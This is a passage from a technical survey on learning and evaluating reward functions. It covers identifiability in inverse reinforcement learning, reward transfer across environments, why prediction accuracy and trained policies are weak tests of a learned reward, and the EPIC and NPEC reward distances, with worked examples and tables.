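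$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \tau_1(s' \mid s,a)\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows which reward functions explain a maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator in one environment. They are exactly those equal to the true reward plus the discounted average potential of the next state, minus the potential of the current state. Each state's potential can be any number, and watching the demonstrator for longer in that environment doesn't narrow it down. The average depends on the environment's dynamics, so under new dynamics it is wrong and the potentials no longer cancel.

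For example, someone leaves home each day either through a park, which leads to a café, or along a street, which leads to a library. They then go home again. With a discount of 0.5, these two reward functions predict the same behaviour:

| Step | Enjoys the park | Enjoys the café |
|---|---|---|
| Leave home through the park | 1 | 0 |
| Leave home along the street | 0 | 0 |
| Go home from the café | 0 | 2 |
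| Go home from the library | 0 | 0 |

Choosing the park is worth 1 point more whether a person gets 1 point from the park now or 2 points from the café one step later, because points one step later are worth half as much. If the café and the library swap buildings, someone who enjoys the park will keep walking through it, while someone who enjoys the café will take the street. According to Cao and colleagues, the basic challenge of learning from demonstrations is to separate what a person likes now from what they expect to like later.

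Under the stricter assumption that the reward depends only on the state, the park cannot have any value of its own, so we would conclude that the person likes the café. But if they actually enjoy the park, a robot that walks in their place will take the wrong route after the swap.

Such a mistake can sometimes be detected from the data. Cao and colleagues derived a test for whether any state-only reward could have produced the observed behaviour. The test has one equation for each state-action pair but only one unknown for each state, so most behaviour will fail it. The walker's behaviour passes because the walker has only one real choice, at home.

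Even when the reward does depend only on the state, the data may not fully determine it. Call two states linked if the agent can reach either one in a single step from the same state, or if a chain of such pairs connects them. Cao and colleagues proved that, when each action in a given state always leads to the same next state, the data determine a state-only reward up to a constant exactly when all states are linked. The café and the library are linked, but home is not linked to either. We can therefore tell from the walker's behaviour that they prefer the café to the library, but not whether they would rather stay at home.

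Designers could add states that record, for instance, which way the person walked, but Skalse and colleagues point out that the learner may have no data about such states.

### Learning from several environments

The alternative is to watch the person again after the café has moved. Where they go then shows whether they wanted the park or the café, so we don't have to assume which kind of reward they have.

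A learner that can design the tasks needs very few of them. In Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the unknown reward depends only on the state and lies between −1 and 1, relative to a reference state worth 0. From any other state, the person can stay or move permanently to the reference state. The learner adds a known bonus or penalty to each state and watches what the person does. If a state is worth 0.3, the person stays when the learner adds nothing, leaves when it subtracts 0.5 and stays when it subtracts 0.25, so the learner can infer that the value is between 0.25 and 0.5. Each demonstration halves the interval for every state at once, so after ten the intervals are about 0.002 wide. But this works only if the person never makes a mistake, even when the two choices differ by only thousandths of a point.

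In an earlier paper, *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Amin and Singh have the learner select several environments and observe behaviour in each. In a simple maze, this method did much better than methods that learn from one environment.

When the learner cannot choose its tasks, it may never identify the reward, since the same task could come up every day. Amin and colleagues limit the number of mistakes instead. The agent keeps a region of possible rewards, in the shape of an ellipsoid, and acts on the one at its centre. When it loses more than a tolerance $\epsilon$, the person demonstrates the right behaviour, which rules out about half of the region. For $d$ unknown values, the number of mistakes is at most

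$$2d(d+1)\ln\frac{4\sqrt{d}}{\epsilon}.$$

With ten values and a tolerance of 0.1, the bound is about 1,065 mistakes. It is therefore useful only where individual mistakes are acceptable and someone notices them.

Two environments can be enough even if nobody designed them for the purpose. Cao and colleagues proved this for maximum-causal-entropy demonstrators who share a reward function but face different dynamics or discount the future differently. Each environment leaves its own set of possible rewards, and the true reward must be in both sets. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the condition into one that is easy to check. Let $T^i_a$ be the table of transition probabilities for action $a$ in environment $i$. The two demonstrators determine the reward up to a constant if and only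 if

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I - \gamma_1 T^1_{a_1} & I - \gamma_2 T^2_{a_1} \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I - \gamma_1 T^1_{a_{|A|}} & I - \gamma_2 T^2_{a_{|A|}} \end{pmatrix} = 2|S| - 1.$$

The matrix has $2|S|$ columns, one for the unknown potential of each state in each environment. If its rank is $2|S|-1$, the only change to the reward that both sets of potentials can produce is a constant. Rolland and colleagues drew random dynamics for 100 environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and the matrix had this rank every time. It also had this rank for two versions of a 100-square grid, one where the agent's moves were random 20 percent of the time and one where they were random 40 percent of the time.

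For the walker before and after the swap, the rank is 4, one short of the required 5. The missing dimension is the value of being at home, which still doesn't affect any choice. That value is irrelevant if the two buildings change places again, but it matters if a closed street makes staying at home an option.

Rolland and colleagues made this distinction precise. Rewards learned in two environments are safe to use in a third exactly when watching a demonstrator in the third would not narrow down the reward any further. This requirement is weaker than identifying the reward, and sometimes it is the only one that can be met. If part of the state changes regardless of what anyone does, like the weather or the stock market, no number of demonstrators can determine the reward up to a constant. For example, a person's choices may not show that they hate rain, because nothing they choose affects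 whether it rains.

In a windy grid with 400 states, demonstrations from four people, each under a different wind, did not determine the reward, yet a policy trained on the learned reward was optimal under winds none of them had faced. Rolland and colleagues also tested a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates. The rank was 552, below the 799 needed to identify the reward, but the learned reward still transferred to a version with much larger fluctuations. When they told the learner that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities, such as sales, it recovered the reward exactly.

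### When the data are limited

The rank condition either holds or fails, and it assumes that the learner knows exactly how often the demonstrators choose each action. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) show how badly relying on the condition can go wrong when data is limited. Their example has a good state worth 1 point per step, a bad state worth 0, and two actions. In one environment, the actions don't affect where the agent goes. In the other, taking one of the actions in the bad state raises the probability of staying there by a small amount $\beta$. The rank condition holds for any $\beta$ above zero.

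With $\beta = 0.01$ and a discount of 0.9, a maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator who weighs one unit of entropy equally with one point of reward picks the worse action 49.8 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random choice. That difference reaches two standard errors after about 200,000 observed choices. With less data, the reward with its sign reversed fits almost equally well. In a third environment, where the agent can choose whether to stay in the good state, an agent trained on the reversed reward tends to leave it.

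Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore measure how different two environments are by the angles between the sets of reward changes that go undetected in each. If the angles are large enough, a reward that makes the demonstrators in both environments nearly optimal transfers to any dynamics with limited loss. They also prove that a reward learned from a single demonstrator transfers to dynamics close enough to the original.

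That last result is compatible with Skalse and Abate's finding that no change is small enough to be safe, because the two rest on different assumptions. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour consider only rewards that depend on the state and action and come from a bounded set, which rules out the enormous compensating errors that the impossibility theorems rely on. Their result is the more encouraging guide for a robot whose real floor differs slightly from the simulated one, provided that those assumptions suit the task.

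Changing the friction in a simulator is easier than collecting human demonstrations, so Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose the environment in which the person demonstrates. The learner first tries each available environment in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly picks the environment that would reveal most about the parts of the reward that matter for transfer and are still uncertain. After $n$ rounds, the worst loss across the available environments shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$, however many environments there are. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than competing methods to learn an equally transferable reward.

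The guarantee assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the learner knows how random the demonstrator is. If the demonstrator departs from that model, the loss includes an extra term proportional to how far they fall short of optimal. For environments outside the available set, some error may remain no matter how much data the learner collects. Like every method that pools environments, this one also needs the person's reward to stay the same in all of them. It would infer the wrong reward from someone who drives more cautiously on ice because ice frightens them, and not only because the car handles differently.

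### Rewards that fail for a new agent

A reward learned by a neural network can be wrong in a new agent's states even if the dynamics never change, because the agent may visit states that the training data barely covered. Suppose the robot is holding a cloth in every clip of a clean table. A reward model that detects only the cloth fits the comparisons perfectly, and an agent can maximise that reward by holding a cloth beside a dirty table. The cloth no longer indicates a clean table because the agent's behaviour is different, even though the dynamics are the same.

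Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied such failures in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They trained reward models on comparisons in benchmark control tasks whose true rewards they knew, then trained agents on the learned rewards. The models predicted held-out comparisons well, but the agents reached unfamiliar states where the learned reward was high and the true reward low. Noisy preferences, partly observable states, and irrelevant features that happened to correlate with the true reward all made the problem worse. Because Tien and colleagues varied these conditions deliberately, their results are good evidence about causes but weaker evidence about how common the failures are elsewhere.

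*On the Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Duan and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a reward model can train agents other than the one it was developed alongside. In methods like that of Christiano and colleagues, people keep correcting the reward model as the agent's behaviour changes. McKinney and colleagues used the finished reward models to train new agents from scratch. In small grid-like environments and simulated robot control, some rewards that had worked for the original agent failed for the new one. How badly they failed depended on the reward model's design and the trajectories it had learned from.

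One plausible explanation is that a new agent starts out clumsy and visits states that the original agent had long stopped visiting, and the final reward model may no longer score those states correctly. If so, keeping early trajectories in the reward model's training data should help, but a new agent may also reach states that no earlier agent reached.

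## Why prediction accuracy and trained policies are weak tests of a learned reward

Researchers who experiment with simulated robots usually know the true reward, because the simulator provides it, but it is still hard to judge how good a learned reward is. They can measure the numerical distance between the two reward functions, check how well the learned one predicts new data, or train an agent on it and watch what the agent does. Any of these tests can pass a harmful reward or fail a harmless one.

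### Numerical distance

The most direct test is to measure the distance between the two reward functions, usually the $L_2$ distance, which is the square root of the summed squared differences. *STARC* points out that this distance can be large between rewards that rank all policies alike and small between rewards that rank them in opposite orders. The two-state example shows both problems. Its original reward gives 1 point for moving from x to y and nothing for the other three steps.

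| Rewards compared | $L_2$ distance | Order of policies |
|---|---|---|
| The original and its double | 1 | Same |
| The original and its shaped version | 2.45 | Same |
| The original and its negative | 2 | Opposite |
| A hundredth of the original and the negative of that | 0.02 | Opposite |

Rescaling every reward to the same size before comparing them would deal with the first and last rows, but not with shaping. The shaped version is harmless, yet it is further from the original than a reward that penalises the one thing the original rewards.

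### Accuracy on held-out data

Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons withheld from its training. In the benchmark tasks of Tien and colleagues, reward models trained on 52,326 comparisons passed this test but still produced bad agents.

| Task | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success when trained on the learned reward | Success when trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
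| Reach a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In most of the feeding data, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to favour a low signed distance between spoon and mouth, so a spoon that had gone past the mouth scored better than one that had reached it. The trained robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. Testing on held-out comparisons could not reveal the mistake because they came from the same kind of recordings.

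*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) analyses prediction error averaged over the distribution that the data come from. If the data can include every step, a sufficiently low error guarantees low regret for an agent that optimises the learned reward. But how low the error must be depends on the distribution, and for any fixed level of error, there are realistic data distributions under which a reward with that error leads to high regret.

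For example, suppose a language model gives three kinds of answer to a question, and a reward model has learned the following scores for them.

| Answer | Share of the data | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Vague | 49.9% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Harmful | 0.1% | 0 | 2 |

The average error is 0.002 points. The reward model picks the better answer in 99.6 percent of random pairs of different answers from the data, and its scores correlate with the true rewards at 0.97. But the policy that maximises the learned reward always gives the harmful answer, so its regret is 1, the largest possible. A tester would need about 1,500 random pairs for a 95 percent chance of seeing the harmful answer even once, and might dismiss a single wrong prediction as noise.

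A lower average error would rule this out. The harmful answer can overtake the clear one only if the errors on those two answers add up to at least 1 point. Such errors add the least to the average, 0.001, when they all fall on the harmful answer. Any average error below 0.001 therefore guarantees that the clear answer still has the highest score. But if the harmful answer is ten times rarer, the threshold falls to 0.0001, and an average error of 0.001 would allow that answer to be overrated by 10 points.

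Collecting different data helps only up to a point. If there are a million harmful answers, at least one makes up no more than a millionth of the data, whatever the distribution. A learned reward can then give that answer the highest score with an average error of just over one in a million.

The same reasoning gives a general bound. Let $D$ be the data distribution, $\varepsilon$ the average absolute error, $\pi^\star$ the best policy and $\hat\pi$ the policy that maximises the learned reward. Under the learned reward, $\hat\pi$ does at least as well as $\pi^\star$. It can only do worse under the true reward because of errors on the answers that the two policies give, so

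$$\text{regret} \;\le\; \varepsilon\left(\max_y \frac{\pi^\star(y)}{D(y)} + \max_y \frac{\hat\pi(y)}{D(y)}\right).$$

In the example this is 0.002 × (2 + 1,000), or about 2. The 1,000 comes from the trained policy always giving an answer that makes up a thousandth of the data. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) uses a similar measure of how far the policy departs from the data, and calls it an amplification factor. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) derives a regret bound from an error calculated after subtracting each prompt's average score, so that harmless offsets don't count. A developer can estimate $\varepsilon$ before training the policy, but not the amplification, because it depends on what the trained policy does.

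One response is to test more heavily on rare answers that an optimised policy might come to favour. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) have experts label answers from a distribution that gives these rare answers extra weight. One of their theorems covers a simple model with many equally rare harmful answers. If 1,000 harmful answers together make up 0.1 percent of the output, experts who label about 20,000 answers chosen this way will find them all with 95 percent confidence. If they label 1.8 million ordinary outputs instead, they will very probably still miss a dozen. The method assumes that the true reward is not too far from the scores the developer already has. Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that developers typically cannot verify this.

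*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) found that, for language models, reward models of similar accuracy can produce policies with quite different regret. This is partly because accuracy counts all mistakes equally. But *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some mistakes do no harm in training or even help.

### Staying close to the starting policy

Developers of language models know that a reward model is less reliable on unfamiliar answers, which is why they penalise the policy for moving away from its starting point. Fluri, Lang and colleagues proved that similar problems persist even with such a penalty. In the example, suppose the starting policy gives the three answers as often as they appear in the data, for an average true reward of 0.75. The formula for the best policy under the usual penalty, with weight $\tau$, gives these results:

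| Penalty weight $\tau$ | Harmful answers after training | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 0.86 |
| 0.2 | 22% | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 98% | 0.02 |

A strong penalty helps here, but the average error doesn't show how strong the penalty must be. If the harmful answer is ten times rarer, it can score 20 with the same average error of 0.002. With $\tau = 0.5$, the trained policy would then give it practically every time. If the reward model's scores could not exceed 2, the rarer answer would be less of a threat, making up about 0.1 percent of the output. So the penalty protects against errors of limited size, but a low average doesn't limit the size of any one error.

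*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) reached a similar conclusion about the shape of the error distribution. If the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that huge overestimates are relatively likely, some policies earn an arbitrarily high learned reward while staying very close to the starting policy and earning no more true reward than it does. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, optimising the learned reward also raises the true reward. The scores of the two open reward models they examined looked mostly light-tailed. But they thought the errors were probably not independent of the true reward, and concluded that the penalty for moving away from the starting policy cannot by itself explain why this kind of training has worked as well as it has.

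A different penalty can give a guarantee. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from the correlation $r$ between learned and true reward on the steps that the starting policy takes. Let $\Delta$ be how much a new policy improves on the starting policy by the true reward, and $\tilde\Delta$ how much by the learned reward, each in standard deviations of that reward under the starting policy. They proved that

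$$\Delta \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\tilde\Delta - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right),$$

where $\chi^2$ measures how differently the two policies distribute their steps, and grows very large when the new policy favours steps that the old one almost never took. In the example, always giving the clear answer has a guaranteed improvement of 0.76 standard deviations. For always giving the harmful answer, the bound is −3.0, so there is no guarantee of any improvement, and the true change is almost exactly that bad.

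The formula's weak point is $r$, which a developer has to estimate from labelled answers. A sample of 300 has a 74 percent chance of containing no harmful answer. With no harmful answer in the sample, the estimated correlation would be perfect and the formula would set the penalty to zero.

In tasks with many steps, what the penalty applies to also matters, because small changes in an agent's choices can add up and lead to states the starting policy never visited. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that, in general, almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can guarantee an improvement. In a simulator of insulin treatment, the starting policy had a true return of about −73,000. An agent trained without a penalty fell to −599,000. The best agent with the usual penalty on action probabilities stayed at −73,000, while one with a $\chi^2$ penalty on the states visited and actions taken there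 improved to −48,000. The two kinds of penalty are the same when a language model's whole answer counts as one action.

### Training a policy and watching it

A learned reward is used to train an agent, so one way to test it is to train the agent and see whether it behaves well. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) call this the rollout method and describe how it can reject a good reward or accept a bad one.

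A false negative occurs when the reward is right but the optimiser fails to find a good policy. This can happen even if the reward model ranks every pair of answers correctly. Razin, Wang and colleagues proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) that training is slow when the reward model gives nearly equal scores to all the answers the language model is likely to produce. Their lower bound on training time rises tenfold when the variance of those scores falls a thousandfold. A less accurate reward model that spreads the scores further apart can therefore produce a better policy in the same time. The variance also depends on which answers are likely, so the same reward model can pass the test with one language model and fail it with another.

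Tien and colleagues checked whether the reward or the optimiser was at fault by comparing two robots' scores under the learned reward. Their badly behaved feeding robot scored 277, while a robot trained on the true reward scored only 124. The optimiser had found a policy with a high learned reward, so the fault lay in the reward. This check requires a policy known to be good, which is easy to obtain in a benchmark. In a new task, recordings of a competent person might serve instead.

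False positives are more dangerous, because nobody looks for the fault. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, an agent can reach three states, and the user prefers A to B and B to C. The learned reward correctly ranks A first but ranks C above B. The trained agent goes to A, as the user wants, so watching it will never reveal the error while A is reachable. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the state the user likes least. The rollout test checked only the top of the ranking, because the order of B and C didn't affect what the agent did when it could reach A.

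*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a similar case of luck. A reward network trained in a simple grid world learned a rule that differed from the true one. Adding a second goal to the grid distorted the network's outputs, but it still produced a good policy. The paper also shows that a learned reward could send the agent to an object that destroys the goal.

How good a learned reward looks can depend on which agent is used to test it. McKinney and colleagues varied how long a simulated running robot trained between rounds of comparisons. With more training, the original agent did better, but new agents trained on the finished reward did worse, possibly because fewer of the compared clips showed clumsy movements. Judging the rewards by the original agent would therefore have ranked them in the wrong order.

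The result can also depend on when the tester stops training. In the 2025 paper *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, new agents trained on the corrected reward for an insulin-dosing task were nearly optimal at first, but they got worse when training went on for much longer than it had while the reward was being repaired.

### What a distance between rewards should do

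Gleave and colleagues propose to address these failures by comparing reward functions directly, without training a policy. They list five properties that a distance between reward functions should have.

A distance between rewards should ignore harmless differences, but the $L_2$ distance doesn't. Gleave and colleagues require a distance of zero between rewards that differ only by potential shaping and positive scaling. *STARC* also requires a distance of zero between rewards that differ by S'-redistribution, which is harmless only while the dynamics stay the same.

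It should be a *pseudometric*. This is a function $d$ that gives two objects a distance of at least zero and satisfies, for all $x$, $y$ and $z$,

$$d(x,x) = 0, \qquad d(x,y) = d(y,x), \qquad d(x,z) \le d(x,y) + d(y,z).$$

An ordinary metric also requires different objects to have a distance above zero. That would be a defect here, because doubling a reward gives a different function that expresses the same wishes. The last condition, the triangle inequality, saves work when the true reward is hard to consult. Suppose a benchmark's designers do the work once to build a stand-in within 0.05 of the true reward. If a learned reward is 0.10 from the stand-in, it is at most 0.15 from the true one.

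The distance should take much less computation than training an agent for every candidate reward. It should also depend little on which steps the tester samples, unlike an average error, which can miss a mistake on a rare answer. Some dependence is unavoidable because, as Gleave and colleagues note, no test that treats the reward as a black box can detect errors on steps it never tries.

Finally, a small distance between the learned and true rewards should mean low regret, though in some environments regret is low even when the distance is large. For example, if the next state is random whatever the agent does, all policies earn the same, so even the worst reward function causes no regret.

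### Two simple candidates

Gleave and colleagues define two distances as baselines, each of which lacks some of these properties. *Episode return correlation* (ERC) compares the total rewards of whole episodes. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the returns under two reward functions, the distance is

$$D_{\text{ERC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}},$$

which runs from 0 for a perfect positive correlation to 1 for a perfect negative one. Scaling doesn't affect it. Shaping does, because it subtracts the starting state's potential from an episode's return, and episodes can start in different states.

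Suppose episodes start equally often at X and at Y, and half of those from each state go well. The first reward gives a good episode 1 point and the second takes 1 point away, so the two are exact opposites. Now shape both with a potential of 10 at X and −10 at Y. If the episodes are long enough for the final potential to fade, the returns are:

| Episode | First reward | Second reward | First, shaped | Second, shaped |
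|---|---|---|---|---|
| From X, bad | 0 | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| From X, good | 1 | −1 | −9 | −11 |
| From Y, bad | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| From Y, good | 1 | −1 | 11 | 9 |

Shaping reduces the distance from 1 to 0.05, because the starting states then account for nearly all the variation in the returns. Shaping two copies of the first reward with potentials of opposite sign just as easily produces the opposite error, a distance of almost 1 between them.

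Comparing only episodes with the same starting state avoids this. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) judge learned rewards by how similarly the learned and true rewards rank 500 trajectories from one starting state. These trajectories come from different stages of training an agent on the true reward, so an agent trained on a faulty reward may behave in ways that none of them include.

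The other baseline, *nearest point in equivalence class* (NPEC), deals with shaping and scaling by searching through them. It takes all the reward functions equivalent to $R_A$, finds the one closest to $R_B$, and divides by the distance that a reward of zero would have had:

$$D_{\text{NPEC}}(R_A,R_B) = \frac{\min_{R \equiv R_A} \lVert R - R_B \rVert}{\min_{R \equiv 0} \lVert R - R_B \rVert}.$$

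Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the average size of the difference over a chosen distribution of steps, and the distance is defined as zero when the denominator is zero. Without the denominator, doubling $R_B$ would double the distance. Searching through the equivalents of both rewards would not work either, because any reward can be scaled down until it is almost zero, which would make every distance zero.

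The division makes NPEC depend on the order of the two rewards, so it is not a pseudometric. Suppose a prompt has four possible answers, shaping can only add the same amount to every score, and differences are measured by their absolute size. Let $R_A$ give one point to the first answer only, and let $R_B$ give one point to each of the first two. Then $D_{\text{NPEC}}(R_A,R_B)$ is 0.5, because $R_A$ accounts for one of the two points in $R_B$. But $D_{\text{NPEC}}(R_B,R_A)$ is 1, because $R_B$ scores the first two answers equally, so any reduction in error on the first is offset by an equal increase on the second.

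The search is also slow. Outside small environments, a program has to look for the best potential by trial and error and may stop before finding it. Both the numerator and the denominator can then come out too large, so their ratio can be wrong in either direction. Gleave and colleagues recommend EPIC, a distance that replaces the search with a formula that removes the shaping from each reward. EPIC was more reliable than both baselines in their tests.

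## Comparing rewards without training a policy: EPIC and DARD

EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, measures the distance between two reward functions. It first rewrites each one in a standard form, so that rewards that differ only by potential shaping become identical. It then measures how closely the two standard forms correlate, so their scale doesn't matter. EPIC doesn't require a trained policy or any knowledge of the dynamics.

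### Removing the shaping

A tester first chooses a distribution of states and a distribution of actions, for example ones that make all states and all actions equally likely. Let $S$ and $S'$ be two independent draws from the distribution of states, and $A$ a draw from the distribution of actions. Gleave and colleagues define the canonicalised reward of a step as

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') - \mathbb{E}[R(s,A,S')] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[R(s',A,S')] - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[R(S,A,S')].$$

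The formula takes the reward for the step, subtracts the average reward for leaving $s$, adds the discounted average reward for leaving $s'$, and subtracts a constant. Shaping $R$ with a potential $\Phi$ changes all four terms. Let $\bar\Phi$ be the average potential of a randomly drawn state.

| Term | What shaping adds to it |
|---|---|
| Reward for the step | $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ |
| Minus the average reward for leaving $s$ | $\Phi(s) - \gamma\bar\Phi$ |
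| Plus the discounted average reward for leaving $s'$ | $\gamma^2\bar\Phi - \gamma\Phi(s')$ |
| Minus the discounted average over all steps | $\gamma\bar\Phi - \gamma^2\bar\Phi$ |

The additions sum to zero, so the shaped and unshaped rewards have the same canonicalised form. This works only if $S$ and $S'$ come from the same distribution, so that $\bar\Phi$ is the same number throughout. The canonicalised reward also ranks policies exactly as $R$ does because, apart from adding a constant, the formula shapes $R$ with a potential equal to the average reward for leaving each state.

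In the two-state example, with both states equally likely, the original reward averages 0.5 for steps from x, 0 for steps from y and 0.25 overall. The step from x to y therefore becomes 1 − 0.5 + 0.5 × 0 − 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.375. The shaped reward averages 1 for steps from x, −1.5 for steps from y and −0.25 overall, so the same step becomes 2 − 1 + 0.5 × (−1.5) − 0.5 × (−0.25), which is also 0.375. The table shows all the steps for these two rewards and for a different reward that gives 1 point for moving from y to x and 0 otherwise.

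| Step | Original, canonicalised | Shaped, canonicalised | Reward for y to x, canonicalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| x to x | −0.375 | −0.375 | −0.125 |
| x to y | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| y to x | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| y to y | −0.125 | −0.125 | −0.375 |

With broad distributions, an error in one step's reward hardly affects other steps. For example, with 100 equally likely states, four equally likely actions and a discount of 0.99, an error of 1 point in one step's reward changes the amount the formula adds to any step's reward by at most 0.0025 points.

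### From correlation to distance

The tester also chooses a coverage distribution, the distribution of steps on which to compare the two rewards. EPIC takes the correlation $\rho$ between the canonicalised rewards over these steps and turns it into a distance between 0 and 1, using the formula that ERC applies to whole episodes:

$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

If all four steps are equally likely, the distance between the original reward and its shaped version is 0. The reward for moving from y to x has a correlation of 0.6 with the original, so its distance from the original is 0.447. Yet always moving is optimal under both this reward and the original, so an agent that finds the best policy for either loses nothing under the other.

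The distance is above zero because the two rewards disagree about other policies. Starting at x, going to y and staying there earns 1 point under the original reward and 0 under the other. If something blocked the way from y back to x, an agent trained on the other reward would have no reason to leave x, and could miss the one point available. EPIC ignores the dynamics, so it counts disagreements that matter only in some environments.

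EPIC also distinguishes small errors from large ones, unlike the test of whether two rewards rank all policies identically. Adding 0.01 points to the original reward for moving from y to x changes how it ranks policies, but the EPIC distance from the original is only 0.004. Reversing the sign of the original reward gives a distance of 1.

### The regret bound

Gleave and colleagues proved that a small distance limits the regret of an agent that finds the best policy for the learned reward. If $R_A$ is the true reward and $R_B$ the learned one, then

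$$\text{regret} \;\le\; \frac{16\,K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B).$$

Here $\lVert R_A\rVert_2$ is the root mean square of the true reward over the coverage distribution, which measures the reward's typical size. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the sum of the discount weights over all time steps. The number $K$ limits how much the coverage distribution can underrepresent the steps that optimal policies take. At any time, no step may be more than $K$ times as likely under either reward's optimal policy as it is in the coverage distribution. For example, if an optimal policy always takes a step that makes up a thousandth of the coverage distribution, $K$ is at least 1,000.

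The 16 is the product of three factors. The first is 2, which undoes the half in EPIC's definition: half the root-mean-square difference between the canonicalised rewards after each is rescaled to size 1. Another 2 arises because the learned reward can both underrate the truly best policy and overrate the policy that is optimal under the learned reward. The remaining 4 comes from returning to the original scale, since the canonicalisation formula has four terms, none larger in typical size than the original reward.

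In the two-state example, $K$ is 4, the typical size of the reward is 0.5, and $1/(1-\gamma)$ is 2. Multiplying these by the 16 gives 64. For the reward function that rewards moving from y to x, the bound is 64 × 0.447 = 28.6, although no policy can get a return above 1.33 and the true regret is zero. The bound is useful only for distances below about 0.02. For the reward with the 0.01-point error, it guarantees a regret of at most 0.25, which is correct but far above the true regret of zero.

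Larger environments make the bound looser. With uniform coverage, $K$ can be as large as the number of combinations of state, action and next state, which is 10 million for 1,000 states and 10 actions. Leaving out unlikely steps reduces $K$, but the bound no longer holds if an optimal policy takes one of them. The bound is therefore more useful for showing that regret approaches zero as the distance does than for certifying a particular reward model. *STARC* criticises the bound for covering only optimal policies, and notes that some of the theory fails if the tester uses one distribution to canonicalise rewards and another to compare them.

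The bound is useful mainly because it does not depend on the dynamics. The same distance limits regret in every environment with the same states, actions and discount, provided that the coverage distribution includes the steps that optimal policies take there. For continuous environments, Gleave and colleagues proved a similar bound by assuming that rewards change gradually between neighbouring steps.

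### Tests on hand-written rewards

An example on a nine-cell grid shows why independence from the dynamics is useful. Gleave and colleagues compared two rewards, Path and Cliff, which have the same best policy if the agent always moves where it intends, so training an agent on each would suggest that they are equivalent. But Cliff has a penalty of 4 points for falling off an edge, and when the agent may slip, the best policy for Cliff takes a safer row, with a penalty of 1 point. EPIC puts the two rewards 0.27 apart. On the same grid, it gives a distance of 0 between a sparse reward and a dense one that look different, because one is a shaped and rescaled version of the other.

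In the next test, PointMass, an agent accelerates left or right along a line and tries to reach the middle. One reward gives a point for being close to the middle, and another is a shaped version of it. EPIC measured a distance of less than 0.001 between them. NPEC, which searches for the best potential, measured 0.58, and ERC, which compares the returns of whole episodes, measured 0.56. The next table shows how long 25 comparisons took and how uncertain the results were.

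| Method | Time | Widest 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC, small sample | 17 seconds | 0.023 |
| EPIC, large sample | 1.9 hours | 0.006 |
| ERC | 23 minutes | 0.016 |
| NPEC | 8.3 hours | 0.316 |
| Training policies instead | 4.1 hours | – |

The paper's main text gives an even longer time for NPEC, 31 hours. The quick version of EPIC needed only 8,192 steps in the environment, compared with 75 million for training policies. However, it looked up rewards nearly 17 million times, because it canonicalises each of 4,096 steps using 4,096 other samples. That many lookups would be impossible if the true reward were a person's judgement rather than a line of code.

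In a simulation of a hopping robot, ERC did better than EPIC at comparing rewards for running with rewards for backflips. EPIC measured a distance of about 0.71, which corresponds to no correlation, between any such pair. ERC measured a smaller distance when both rewards favoured the same direction of travel.

### Learned rewards in a maze

For alignment, it matters more whether EPIC can evaluate learned rewards. Gleave and colleagues tested this in PointMaze, where an agent has to get around a wall to reach a goal. They learned rewards by regression on the true reward's values, from comparisons, and with two versions of AIRL, a method that learns from demonstrations. They then trained new agents on each reward, both in the original maze and in one where the wall had been moved to block the old route.

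The table shows each reward's EPIC distance from the true reward for three coverage distributions: steps taken by an agent acting at random, steps taken by an expert, and steps from a mixture of the two. The last two columns are returns under the true reward, where higher (closer to zero) is better.

| Reward | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, new maze |
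|---|---|---|---|---|---|
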